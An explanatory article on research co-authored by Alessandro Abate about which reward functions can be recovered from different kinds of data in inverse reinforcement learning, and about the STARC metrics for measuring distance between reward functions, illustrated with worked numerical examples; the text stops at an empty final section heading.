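# Alessandro Abate's work on the partial identifiability of rewards and the STARC metrics

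## Reward functions and the changes that leave a task the same

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to every step a machine might take, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard for most real tasks, so researchers often infer one from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. This is called reward learning, and when the data consists of observed behaviour, it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

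A learnt reward function can fit all of its data and still differ from the true one. If two reward functions would lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can separate them, and an algorithm with unlimited data may return either. The reward function is then only partially identifiable. How much this matters depends on how the learnt function differs from the true one. Doubling every reward does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of courses of action unchanged, but a learnt function that ranks a harmful course of action above a harmless one can lead to harm.

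The Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate co-wrote two papers on this problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of each common kind. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), defines a family of distances between reward functions for measuring how far a learnt reward is from the true one.

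Joar Skalse is the first author of both papers, jointly with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts on the ICML paper. Their co-authors on the ICML paper are Stuart Russell, Abate and Adam Gleave, and Skalse's co-authors on the ICLR paper are Lucy Farnik, Sumeet Ramesh Motwani, Erik Jenner, Gleave and Abate. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate* page, Abate is Professor of Verification and Control and works mainly on the formal verification and control theory of complex dynamical models, which includes proving mathematically that a safety-critical system will behave as it should. Skalse (2025) collects this research in a doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and says that Abate supervised it and commented on the writing. Skalse claims the theorems in the thesis as individual work, apart from some that Skalse and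 Farrugia-Roberts proved together for the ICML paper. So it would be wrong to credit Abate with the main proofs, though Abate contributed to the whole line of work as supervisor and co-author.

### Tasks, policies and the policy ordering

Both papers model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Skalse and colleagues write as (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s by action a to state s′. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ.

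A policy π is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state, and its worth is the expected total discounted reward,

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …],

where the average covers the chance in the starting state, in the transitions and in the policy's own choices. A policy with the highest possible J is optimal. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J, from worst to best. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same policy ordering if, for every pair of policies π and π′, J₁(π) > J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

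A small example is a task with one state and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, which all lead back to that state. The reward function R₁ = (2, 1, 0) gives 2 for a₁, 1 for a₂ and 0 for a₃. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a policy that takes the actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ has J₁ = 10(2p₁ + p₂). Always taking a₁ gives J₁ = 20, always taking a₂ gives 10, and always taking a₃ gives 0. Tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between a₁ and a₃ gives 10, the same as always taking a₂.

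Raising the middle reward gives (2, 1.5, 0). The actions keep their rank order and a₁ is still the best, but always taking a₂ is now worth 15 while the coin toss is still worth 10. This breaks the tie and so changes the policy ordering. Because the ordering includes policies that act at random, it depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their rank.

Both reward functions make a₁ the best action, so someone who only wants an optimal policy can ignore this. Skalse and colleagues care about the whole ordering of policies because, in practice, people often use learning algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find the best one. If an algorithm stops at a suboptimal policy, the ranking of suboptimal policies has to be right too.

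### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Some changes to a reward function preserve the entire ordering of policies. The simplest is positive linear scaling, which multiplies every reward, and therefore every J, by the same positive constant c. For example, changing (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0) makes the three constant policies worth 200, 100 and 0, so their order stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ordering, and zero would make all policies equal.

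Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Designers like to add bonus rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but a careless bonus changes the task. When Randlov and Alstrom (1998) taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards the goal, it learnt to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. A bonus of this form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′, where Φ (the potential) is any function that gives a number to each state.

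Suppose there are two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The reward for moving from A to B changes by 0.9·10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for moving back changes by 0.9·0 − 10 = −10. An agent that starts in A and makes the round trip gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later. The loss is discounted by 0.9, so the net gain is 9 − 0.9·10 = 0. An agent that goes to B and stays there also gains nothing overall, because each further step in B changes the reward by 0.9·10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these changes is −9, which cancels the bonus for arriving. If the designer had included the bonus of 9 but left out the penalty for going back, an agent could have moved between the two states forever and collected a discounted total of about 47.

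The same cancellation happens along any path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁), the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line until only −Φ(s₀) remains. For each policy, as Skalse and colleagues prove,

J₂(π) = J₁(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The shift depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's J changes by the same amount and the ordering of policies stays the same. The three-action task has only one state, so shaping adds the same number, (0.9 − 1)·Φ, to all three rewards. With Φ = −10, the rewards change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1) and every J rises by 10.

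The ICML paper added S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal chance. A reward function that pays 1 in both cases and one that pays −9 in the first case and 11 in the second have the same mean, 1. Since J is itself an average, it depends only on that mean. In symbols, R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

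for every state s and action a, with S′ drawn according to τ(s, a). The definition also covers any change at all to the reward of an impossible step. A transition with probability zero could carry a reward of a million without affecting the worth of any policy. If reward functions depended only on the state and the action, there would be nothing to redistribute; it is because R may also depend on s′ that this extra freedom exists.

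### The policy-ordering theorem

The ICML paper left open whether any other change preserves the ordering. Skalse and Abate (2023) settled the question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the AAAI conference. When the states, the actions, τ, μ₀ and γ are fixed and the agent can reach every state, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by some combination of positive linear scaling, potential shaping (with that γ) and S′-redistribution (with that τ).

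One can check this by hand in the three-action task. Suppose a reward function (x, y, z) orders policies the same way as (2, 1, 0). Under the original rewards, always taking a₂ ties with the coin toss between a₁ and a₃, so y must be exactly halfway between x and z. Always taking a₁ beats always taking a₃, so x must be larger than z. Every such reward function therefore has the form (2c + k, c + k, k) with c positive. This is the original multiplied by c and shifted by k, and a constant shift is what potential shaping does in a task with one state. So (3, 2, 1) and (200, 100, 0) belong to the group, but (2, 1.5, 0) does not.

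The general proof also relies on comparisons between mixtures, but in more dimensions. For each policy, Skalse and Abate record the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. J is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the mean reward for that state and action. J depends on the policy only through the visit counts and on the reward only through the means, so S′-redistribution has no effect.

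If two functions of this linear kind, J₁ and J₂, rank all policies alike, then J₁ = a·J₂ + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Scaling R₂ by a removes the factor, and shaping it with a potential of −b on the starting states and 0 elsewhere removes the constant. The two reward functions then have identical J, and Skalse and Abate count dimensions to show how they can still differ. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|·|A| mean rewards. The visit counts of all policies span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 independent directions, so the mean rewards can move in |S| − 1 directions without changing J for any policy. Potential shaping, with a potential that averages zero over the starting states, supplies all |S| − 1 of these directions, so any difference that remains after shaping is S′-redistribution.

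The theorem holds for one environment at a time. Two interchangeable reward functions remain so if the starting distribution μ₀ changes, as long as the agent can still reach every state, but a change in τ or γ can make them differ. If the first outcome of the earlier action with rewards (−9, 11) now has a 90 per cent chance, the action's mean reward drops to −7, while the mean of (1, 1) is still 1. Shaping also depends on the discount rate. If the designer computes the bonuses for A and B with γ = 0.9 and the agent then discounts at 0.5, the round trip gains 9 − 0.5·10 = 4, so the agent can again collect extra reward by going in circles.

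Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, apart from positive scaling, potential-based bonuses are the only safe ones for a designer who does not know τ. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other bonus may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the task. Skalse and Abate show, however, that two particular reward functions can share a policy ordering under every possible τ even if they differ by more than shaping and scaling. In their example, R₁ gives 1 when action a₁ in state s₁ leads back to s₁ and 0.5 when it leads to s₂, R₂ swaps the two numbers, and all other rewards are zero. Whatever τ is, both reward functions rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with earlier occasions counting for more, so the orderings agree. Yet no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. This does not contradict the 1999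 result, which concerns bonuses that are safe to add to any reward function, whereas the swap works for this particular pair.

The theorem matters to the ICML paper because listing the reward functions that fit the data does not show whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful. If they all differ from the true reward only by scaling, shaping and redistribution, an algorithm can pick any of them and still rank every policy correctly in that environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, reaches this conclusion for two standard models of a noisy expert, provided the expert behaves as the model assumes.

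The STARC paper uses the theorem for a different purpose, to measure how far apart two reward functions are. This requires deciding which reward functions count as the same, and Skalse and colleagues treat two as the same when they give the same ordering of policies. Their distance must therefore be zero between (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0), and above zero between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.5, 0).

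## What each kind of data reveals about the reward

A learning algorithm observes the true reward function only indirectly, through data such as an expert's policy or a person's choices between recordings. In the ICML paper, Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the expert's policy, and for comparisons it is the probability of each answer. If R* is the true reward function, the algorithm observes f(R*), and with unlimited data it learns some R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). Reward functions with the same f form a group, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

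The use of a learnt reward can also be written as a function g, where g(R) is, for example, the set of optimal policies for R or the policy ordering. Data from f are safe for the use g if f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′), because then every reward function that the algorithm might return leads to the same result as the true one. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g. They use the same symbol to compare two data sources, where f ≤ g means that f determines everything about R that g does. If g(R) can be computed from f(R) alone, then f ≤ g, because computation can't add information about R. The order is partial because two sources can each determine something about R that the other doesn't.

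The framework makes two assumptions: that the data are unlimited, and that f correctly describes how the person behaves or answers.

### Demonstrations

An optimal policy leaves a great deal open. In the three-action task, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both make a₁ the only best action, so an optimal expert always takes a₁ and no number of demonstrations can separate them. In general, Skalse and colleagues show, R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of states satisfies

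E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the highest expected total that an agent can earn from s under R₂. For (2, 0, 1) with γ = 0.9 it equals 20, and the left-hand side is 20 for a₁, 18 for a₂ and 19 for a₃.

This result assumes that an expert with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. Otherwise an action the expert never takes could still be optimal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Recordings of an optimal expert narrow down the reward even less than the full policy does, because the expert may never enter some states. Rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there.

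An optimal policy is all that's needed to act optimally in the same environment, but it rarely determines the policy ordering. Skalse proves that in every task, except those with one state and two actions, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies but different policy orderings. In some cases, an optimal policy does determine the ordering. For example, if the expert in the three-action task takes both a₁ and a₂, the two must be equally good and a₃ must be worse.

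An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where the advantage A*(s, a) is the change in expected total reward from taking a once and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally throughout. Under the reward (2, 1, 0), the advantages are 0, −1 and −2, so with β = 1 the expert chooses the three actions with probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Under (2, 0, 1), the probabilities are (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), and enough demonstrations will show the difference. One can also recover the advantages from the probabilities. Under (2, 1, 0), for example, the second action's advantage is log(0.245/0.665), or about −1.

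The reward (5, 4, 3), however, has the same advantages as (2, 1, 0), so it produces the same policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) policy, another common model of a noisy expert, which maximises expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Either policy therefore determines the policy ordering. If β is known, it also determines the scale of the reward. For example, doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives the sharper policy (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). If β is unknown, the scale can't be recovered, because (2, 1, 0) with β = 2 gives the same probabilities. This doesn't affect the policy ordering, which is the same at either scale.

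The mistakes carry information because their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. By contrast, an expert who picked an action at random in one step out of ten and otherwise acted optimally would take a₂ and a₃ equally often under both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and so would reveal no more than an optimal expert.

### Returns and comparisons

Other methods ask people to judge behaviour. A trajectory is an endless sequence of steps from a starting state, and its return G is the discounted total of its rewards. In the three-action task, the exact return of every trajectory determines the reward function. For example, always taking a₁ returns 20, so the reward for a₁ is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Skalse and colleagues show that in larger tasks, returns don't reveal potential shaping if the potential is zero in every starting state. The bonuses for moving between A and B in the earlier example are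 shaping of this kind if the agent always starts in A. Returns also don't reveal rewards on steps that the agent can never reach.

People find it easier to say which of two recordings is better. The usual model of such answers, which Skalse and colleagues adopt, gives the probability that a person prefers ζ₂ to ζ₁ as

exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))).

If the two returns are close, the person often picks the worse one. Suppose that ζ₁ and ζ₂ may be fragments, meaning finite stretches of behaviour, and compare a single step with a fragment that contains no steps and so returns 0. If p is the probability that the person prefers the step, rearranging the formula gives

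R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1 and the rewards (2, 1, 0), people would prefer a₁ to nothing in 88.1 per cent of cases, a₂ in 73.1 per cent and a₃ in 50 per cent. These percentages determine the three rewards exactly. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the whole reward function, except for the rewards of impossible steps.

Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, on unlimited data and on very flexible comparisons. Asking a person whether one step is better than nothing is an odd question. The formula also needs exact probabilities, and large rewards can be told apart only by how often people make rare errors. A reward of 5 means about 7 wrong answers in 1,000, and a reward of 6 means about 2.5. If people instead misjudged one comparison in ten, regardless of the size of the reward, p would be 0.9 for every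 good step and the formula would give them all a reward of 2.2.

Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave the reward slightly more ambiguous, because they depend only on differences between returns. Changing the reward from (2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 3) adds 30 to every return, so it doesn't affect the comparisons. In general, potential shaping can't be detected from these comparisons if the potential has the same value in every starting state.

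Someone who never made a mistake would reveal less, since each answer would show which return is higher but not by how much. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while a risky action ends it with a reward of 3 or 0 at equal odds. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 would not change any of this person's answers when comparing fragments. But it would lower the risky action's average reward from 1.5 to 0.75, making the safe action the better choice. Noiseless comparisons of fragments can therefore fail even to identify an optimal policy.

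How much noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments leave open about the reward depends on the task, and Skalse and colleagues could give only bounds. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the comparisons. In some tasks, neither does any other change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero rewards at zero. In other tasks, ties rule out everything except scaling. For example, if action a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, then taking a₂ once is worth exactly as much as taking a₁ twice, and only scaling preserves that tie.

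The ICML paper lists some changes to R that noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal, but it doesn't show that there are no others. Skalse and Abate (2024) later proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the only order-preserving changes to G that an ordinary reward function can express are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. So if γ is at least 0.5 and the comparisons cover all trajectories, including any that are impossible in the environment, they determine R up to positive scaling and potential shaping with equal potentials in the starting states.

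Ranking trajectories can show the gaps between rewards because trajectories have parts that can be recombined, whereas ranking three unrelated objects shows nothing about the gaps between them. In the three-action task, always taking a₂ returns 10 under (2, 1, 0). When γ is at least 0.5, sums of selected terms from 1, γ, γ² and so on can take any value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so some sequence of a₁ and a₃ also returns exactly 10. Under (2, 1.5, 0), the two no longer tie, and a person who makes no mistakes would report the difference.

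The table applies the results of Skalse and colleagues to the three-action task, assuming β is known. Every kind of data in the table except an optimal policy distinguishes the reward (2, 1, 0) from (2, 0, 1).

| Data | Changes to the reward that stay hidden | Separates (2, 1, 0) from (5, 4, 3)? | Separates (2, 1, 0) from (4, 2, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any that keep the same actions optimal | No | No |
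| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | No | Yes |
| Exact returns of trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start; unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at the start; unreachable steps | No | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and impossible steps; in some tasks more | Yes | No |
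| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least scaling, shaping with equal potentials at the start, and unreachable steps | No | No |

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities always leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source does alone. For example, the Q-function of a policy gives the expected total reward after each first action. It determines R up to S′-redistribution, so it doesn't show how an action's reward varies with the next state. Exact returns do show this, but they don't reveal potential shaping. Together, the two sources determine the reward except on steps that the agent can't reach. In practice the gain may be small, because most common sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

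Demonstrations from Boltzmann-rational and MCE experts determine the policy ordering, so Skalse calls their ambiguity unproblematic, provided that the expert behaves as the model assumes and the environment stays the same. The theorems support this, but the result is of limited use for demonstrations. Someone who has unlimited demonstrations and plans to stay in the same environment could often just copy the expert. One of the main reasons to infer a reward from demonstrations is to use it in a different environment, where the guarantee no longer holds. The result matters more for comparisons, which don't supply a policy to copy.

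### Using the reward in a new environment

A robot in a real building might use a reward function that an algorithm learned in a simulator, where actions have slightly different effects. In the earlier example, rewards of (1, 1) and (−9, 11) for an action's two outcomes are interchangeable at 50/50 odds but have different means at 90/10. Skalse and colleagues show that the error can be of any size. If the odds change for some actions, then for any choice of mean rewards for those actions in the new environment, there is a reward function that produces them and differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old environment.

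The proof amounts to solving two equations. If x and y are the rewards for the two outcomes, the old data require 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. A mean of 100 in the new environment requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 100, and x = 124.75 and y = −122.75 satisfy both. A solution exists whenever the two sets of odds differ, though a smaller change requires more extreme rewards. If the odds move only from 50/50 to 51/49, x has to be 4,951 and y has to be −4,949. An algorithm that prefers moderate rewards would not return such numbers, but only because of that preference, since the data allow them.

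The theorem covers every data source that can be computed from a Q-function, including all the expert policies above. It doesn't cover noisy comparisons, because the person making them sees which outcome occurred and values it accordingly. Even so, comparisons of whole trajectories give no information about steps that were unreachable in the old environment but are reachable in the new one. Comparisons of fragments miss fewer steps, only those that were impossible in the old environment.

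All of this depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Many researchers write rewards as R(s, a), which leaves nothing to redistribute. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues say that this choice is usually a formality when designing a task, because extra states can record what happened and carry the reward. When a reward is learned from data, however, the data may not cover those extra states. Writing R(s, a) then assumes that the person whose preferences are being learned doesn't care which outcome follows an action, and this may be false.

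The restriction also doesn't remove the whole problem, because some potential shaping survives it. All of it survives if every action has only one possible outcome. Take the states A and B again, with potentials of 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that the action "go" always moves the agent to the other state. The shaping bonus for "go" in A is then 9, and it can be written as a reward for taking the action, regardless of where it leads. In a new environment where "go" fails and leaves the agent in A, the agent could repeat it forever and collect a discounted total of 90 without ever reaching B.

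### Learning from several environments

Watching the expert in a second environment can expose such errors. An expert who cared about the 9 would keep pressing "go" even where it fails, and a real expert wouldn't. Likewise, knowing that the action with two outcomes has an average reward of 1 at both 50/50 and 90/10 odds is enough to conclude that both rewards are 1. With more possible outcomes, this calculation needs more environments.

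According to Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recent work on MCE experts shows that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Because demonstrations take substantial resources to collect, they ask which environments to choose. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment expected to provide the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. An error can remain in an environment outside the set, regardless of how much more data is collected, if behaviour there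 depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

In one test with 100 random mazes, choosing environments this way worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An MCE expert wanders at random in an open maze of this kind, which shows that all reachable squares are worth the same.

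A test on randomly generated tasks suggests that using several environments can matter more than how they are chosen. When the ten training environments differed from one another by similar amounts, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.182 after 100 demonstrations in a single environment, 0.032 after cycling through all ten and 0.029 with active selection. When the differences were uneven, active selection helped much more, and the corresponding losses were 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126. All the active-selection results, including the one for the mazes, come from a version of the method that skips the initial phase the proof relies on. The method also assumes small tasks, rewards of the form R(s, a) that are linear in known features, and an expert whose β is known.

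### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Sometimes no more data are available and one has to act on an ambiguous reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the test f ≤ g is too strict for this situation. Suppose the data leave two candidate rewards for three actions, (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The best actions differ, so the ICML framework classes the data as unsafe for finding an optimal policy. Yet taking a₁ loses nothing under the first candidate and only 0.1 under the second.

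Lazzati and Metelli propose picking the decision whose worst loss, over all reward functions that fit the data, is smallest. They say that an equal mixture of a₁ and a₂ does even better in their example, but this seems to be a slip, because the mixture loses 0.5 under (1, 0, 0). The best mixture takes a₁ about 91 per cent of the time, and its worst loss is about 0.09.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (ICLR 2026) gives an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. In a small simulated driving task, the true difference in value between two policies was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fitted the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward function from the set could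 be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy the person preferred.

Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious, and the calculation is often hard. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Because J is linear in the reward for a fixed policy, one can do this by planning with the average of those reward functions. The result depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some policies more likely than others to be the one an expert demonstrates, so Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that remove this bias and derive a formula for the average. Their choice is a reasonable convention when no other information is available,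 but it adds no evidence about which reward function is the true one.

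## How the STARC metrics measure the distance between two rewards

The straight-line (L2) distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, is simple to compute but doesn't reliably show how differently they order policies. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (7, 5, 3) are √(25 + 16 + 9) ≈ 7.07 apart, but they order all policies identically because the second is twice the first plus 3. Multiplying (2, 1, 0) by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two reward functions that are only about 0.045 apart but order all policies in opposite ways.

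Skalse and colleagues also criticise two other ways to check a learnt reward. One is to test it on held-out data, but an agent that optimises the reward may move into situations that the data don't cover. The other is to train an agent on the learnt reward and score its behaviour with the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may be due to the training rather than the reward.

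STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics compare the two reward functions directly. They take the true reward as an input, so they are useful for proofs and for tests in which the researcher already knows it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such distances particularly suitable for such tests because they don't require training a policy.

### The three steps

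The first step, canonicalisation, replaces a reward function R with a fixed representative c(R) of all the reward functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues require c to be linear. Their main example is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

V(s) is the expected discounted total reward under R from starting in state s and following a fixed policy π. Any π works if the same one is used for every reward function. The formula gives the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout.

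Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The V terms remove shaping, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the change in the V terms cancels the added reward. If states A and B again have potentials of 0 and 10, with γ = 0.9, and all rewards come from the shaping, then V(A) = 0 and V(B) = −10. The bonus of 9 for moving from A to B becomes 9 + 0.9·(−10) − 0 = 0, and the penalty of −10 for moving back becomes −10 + 0 + 10 = 0.

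In the three-action task, if π picks each action with equal probability, it earns an average of 1 per step under R₁ = (2, 1, 0), so V = 10. VAL then adds 0.9·10 − 10 = −1 to every reward, which gives (1, 0, −1). With one state and this π, VAL subtracts the mean reward, so (7, 5, 3) becomes (2, 0, −2) and (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, −1, 0).

The second step removes differences of scale by dividing c(R) by its size under some norm n. The L2 norm of (1, 0, −1) is √2 and that of (2, 0, −2) is 2√2, so both become (1, 0, −1)/√2. A reward function such as (5, 5, 5), under which all policies have equal value, canonicalises to zero, and the second step leaves it at zero.

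The third step measures the distance m between the two results. In symbols,

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), or 0 if c(R) = 0.

The metric m can be the distance given by any norm, or any other metric that stays within constant factors of a norm's distance, such as the angle between the two standardised rewards. With L2 for both n and m, R₁ is at distance 0 from (7, 5, 3) and distance 2 from −R₁. Its distance from (2, 0, 1) is the length of (1, 0, −1)/√2 − (1, −1, 0)/√2 = (0, 1, −1)/√2, which is 1.

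### Choosing a member of the family

The distance depends on the choice of c, n and m. If π always takes a₃, for example, VAL subtracts the reward of a₃ instead of the mean. R₁ then stays at (2, 1, 0), while (2, 0, 1) still becomes (1, −1, 0). The distance between them rises from 1 to about 1.17.

The minimal canonicalisation picks the equivalent reward function with the smallest norm. Under the L2 norm, this function is unique and is the orthogonal projection of R onto the space of representatives. In the three-action task, the equivalents of R₁ are (2 + k, 1 + k, k), and k = −1 gives the smallest norm, so the result agrees with VAL under the uniform policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses this version and halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, R₁ and (2, 0, 1) are 0.5 apart.

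The minimal version is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments. VAL needs only an estimate of V and samples of what each action leads to, both of which are available wherever reinforcement learning works. However, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), estimating V takes substantially more computation than the sampling used in two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD.

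An appendix to the STARC paper suggests computing V in a different environment where the calculation is easy. This seems to be a mistake, because it works for shaping but not for redistribution. Rewards that are equivalent in one environment, such as (1, 1) and (−9, 11) when both outcomes are equally likely, can have different means in another. V then differs between the two rewards, so VAL can give them different representatives.

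All STARC metrics depend on the transition function τ and the discount rate γ, as the policy ordering does. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the τ of the environment in which the learnt reward will be tested, even if it was learnt in a different one.

### Worst-case regret

A distance between rewards is useful if it indicates how much harm the learnt reward could do. Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the learnt one. Someone who trusts R₂ will be willing to move from a policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Worst-case regret is the largest loss that such a move can cause, as a share of the range of J₁:

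regret(R₁, R₂) = max [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / (max J₁ − min J₁),

where the first maximum covers all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have the same best action, a₁, but can rank other policies very differently. Under (2, 0, 1), an even mix of a₁ and a₂ earns 1 per step, the same as always taking a₃. Under (2, 1, 0), the mix earns 1.5 and a₃ earns nothing. Switching from the mix to a₃ therefore loses 1.5 per step out of a range of 2. No switch that avoids lowering the reward under (2, 0, 1) loses more, so the worst-case regret is 0.75.

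Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all R₁ and R₂,

regret(R₁, R₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance then guarantees a small loss. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance of 1 between any two different reward functions is sound with U = 1, but it places (2, 1, 0) as far from (200, 100, 0) as from its own negative. So they also ask for completeness, which requires a positive constant L such that

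regret(R₁, R₂) ≥ L · d(R₁, R₂).

This rules out large distances between reward functions that can do each other little harm. (The formal definitions multiply by the range of J₁ instead of dividing by it, to allow for true rewards that value all policies equally. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards of that kind.)

All STARC metrics are sound and complete. It follows that the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions order all policies identically.

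The table compares R₁ = (2, 1, 0) with several learnt rewards, using VAL with the uniform policy and L2 norms.

| Learnt reward | After canonicalisation | Angle to R₁ | Distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5, 3) | (2, 0, −2) | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1.5, 0) | (0.83, 0.33, −1.17) | 16° | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 60° | 1 | 0.75 |
| (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | none | 1 | 1 |
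| (−2, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 180° | 2 | 1 |

Regret tends to rise with distance, but not in proportion to it. The constant reward (5, 5, 5) is no further from R₁ than (2, 0, 1) is, yet it permits any swap, including from always a₁ to always a₃. For this task the tightest constants are L = 0.5, which the last row attains, and U ≈ 1.15. Pairs such as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) come close to the upper limit, with a regret of 0.01 at a distance of 0.0087.

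### Why the bounds hold

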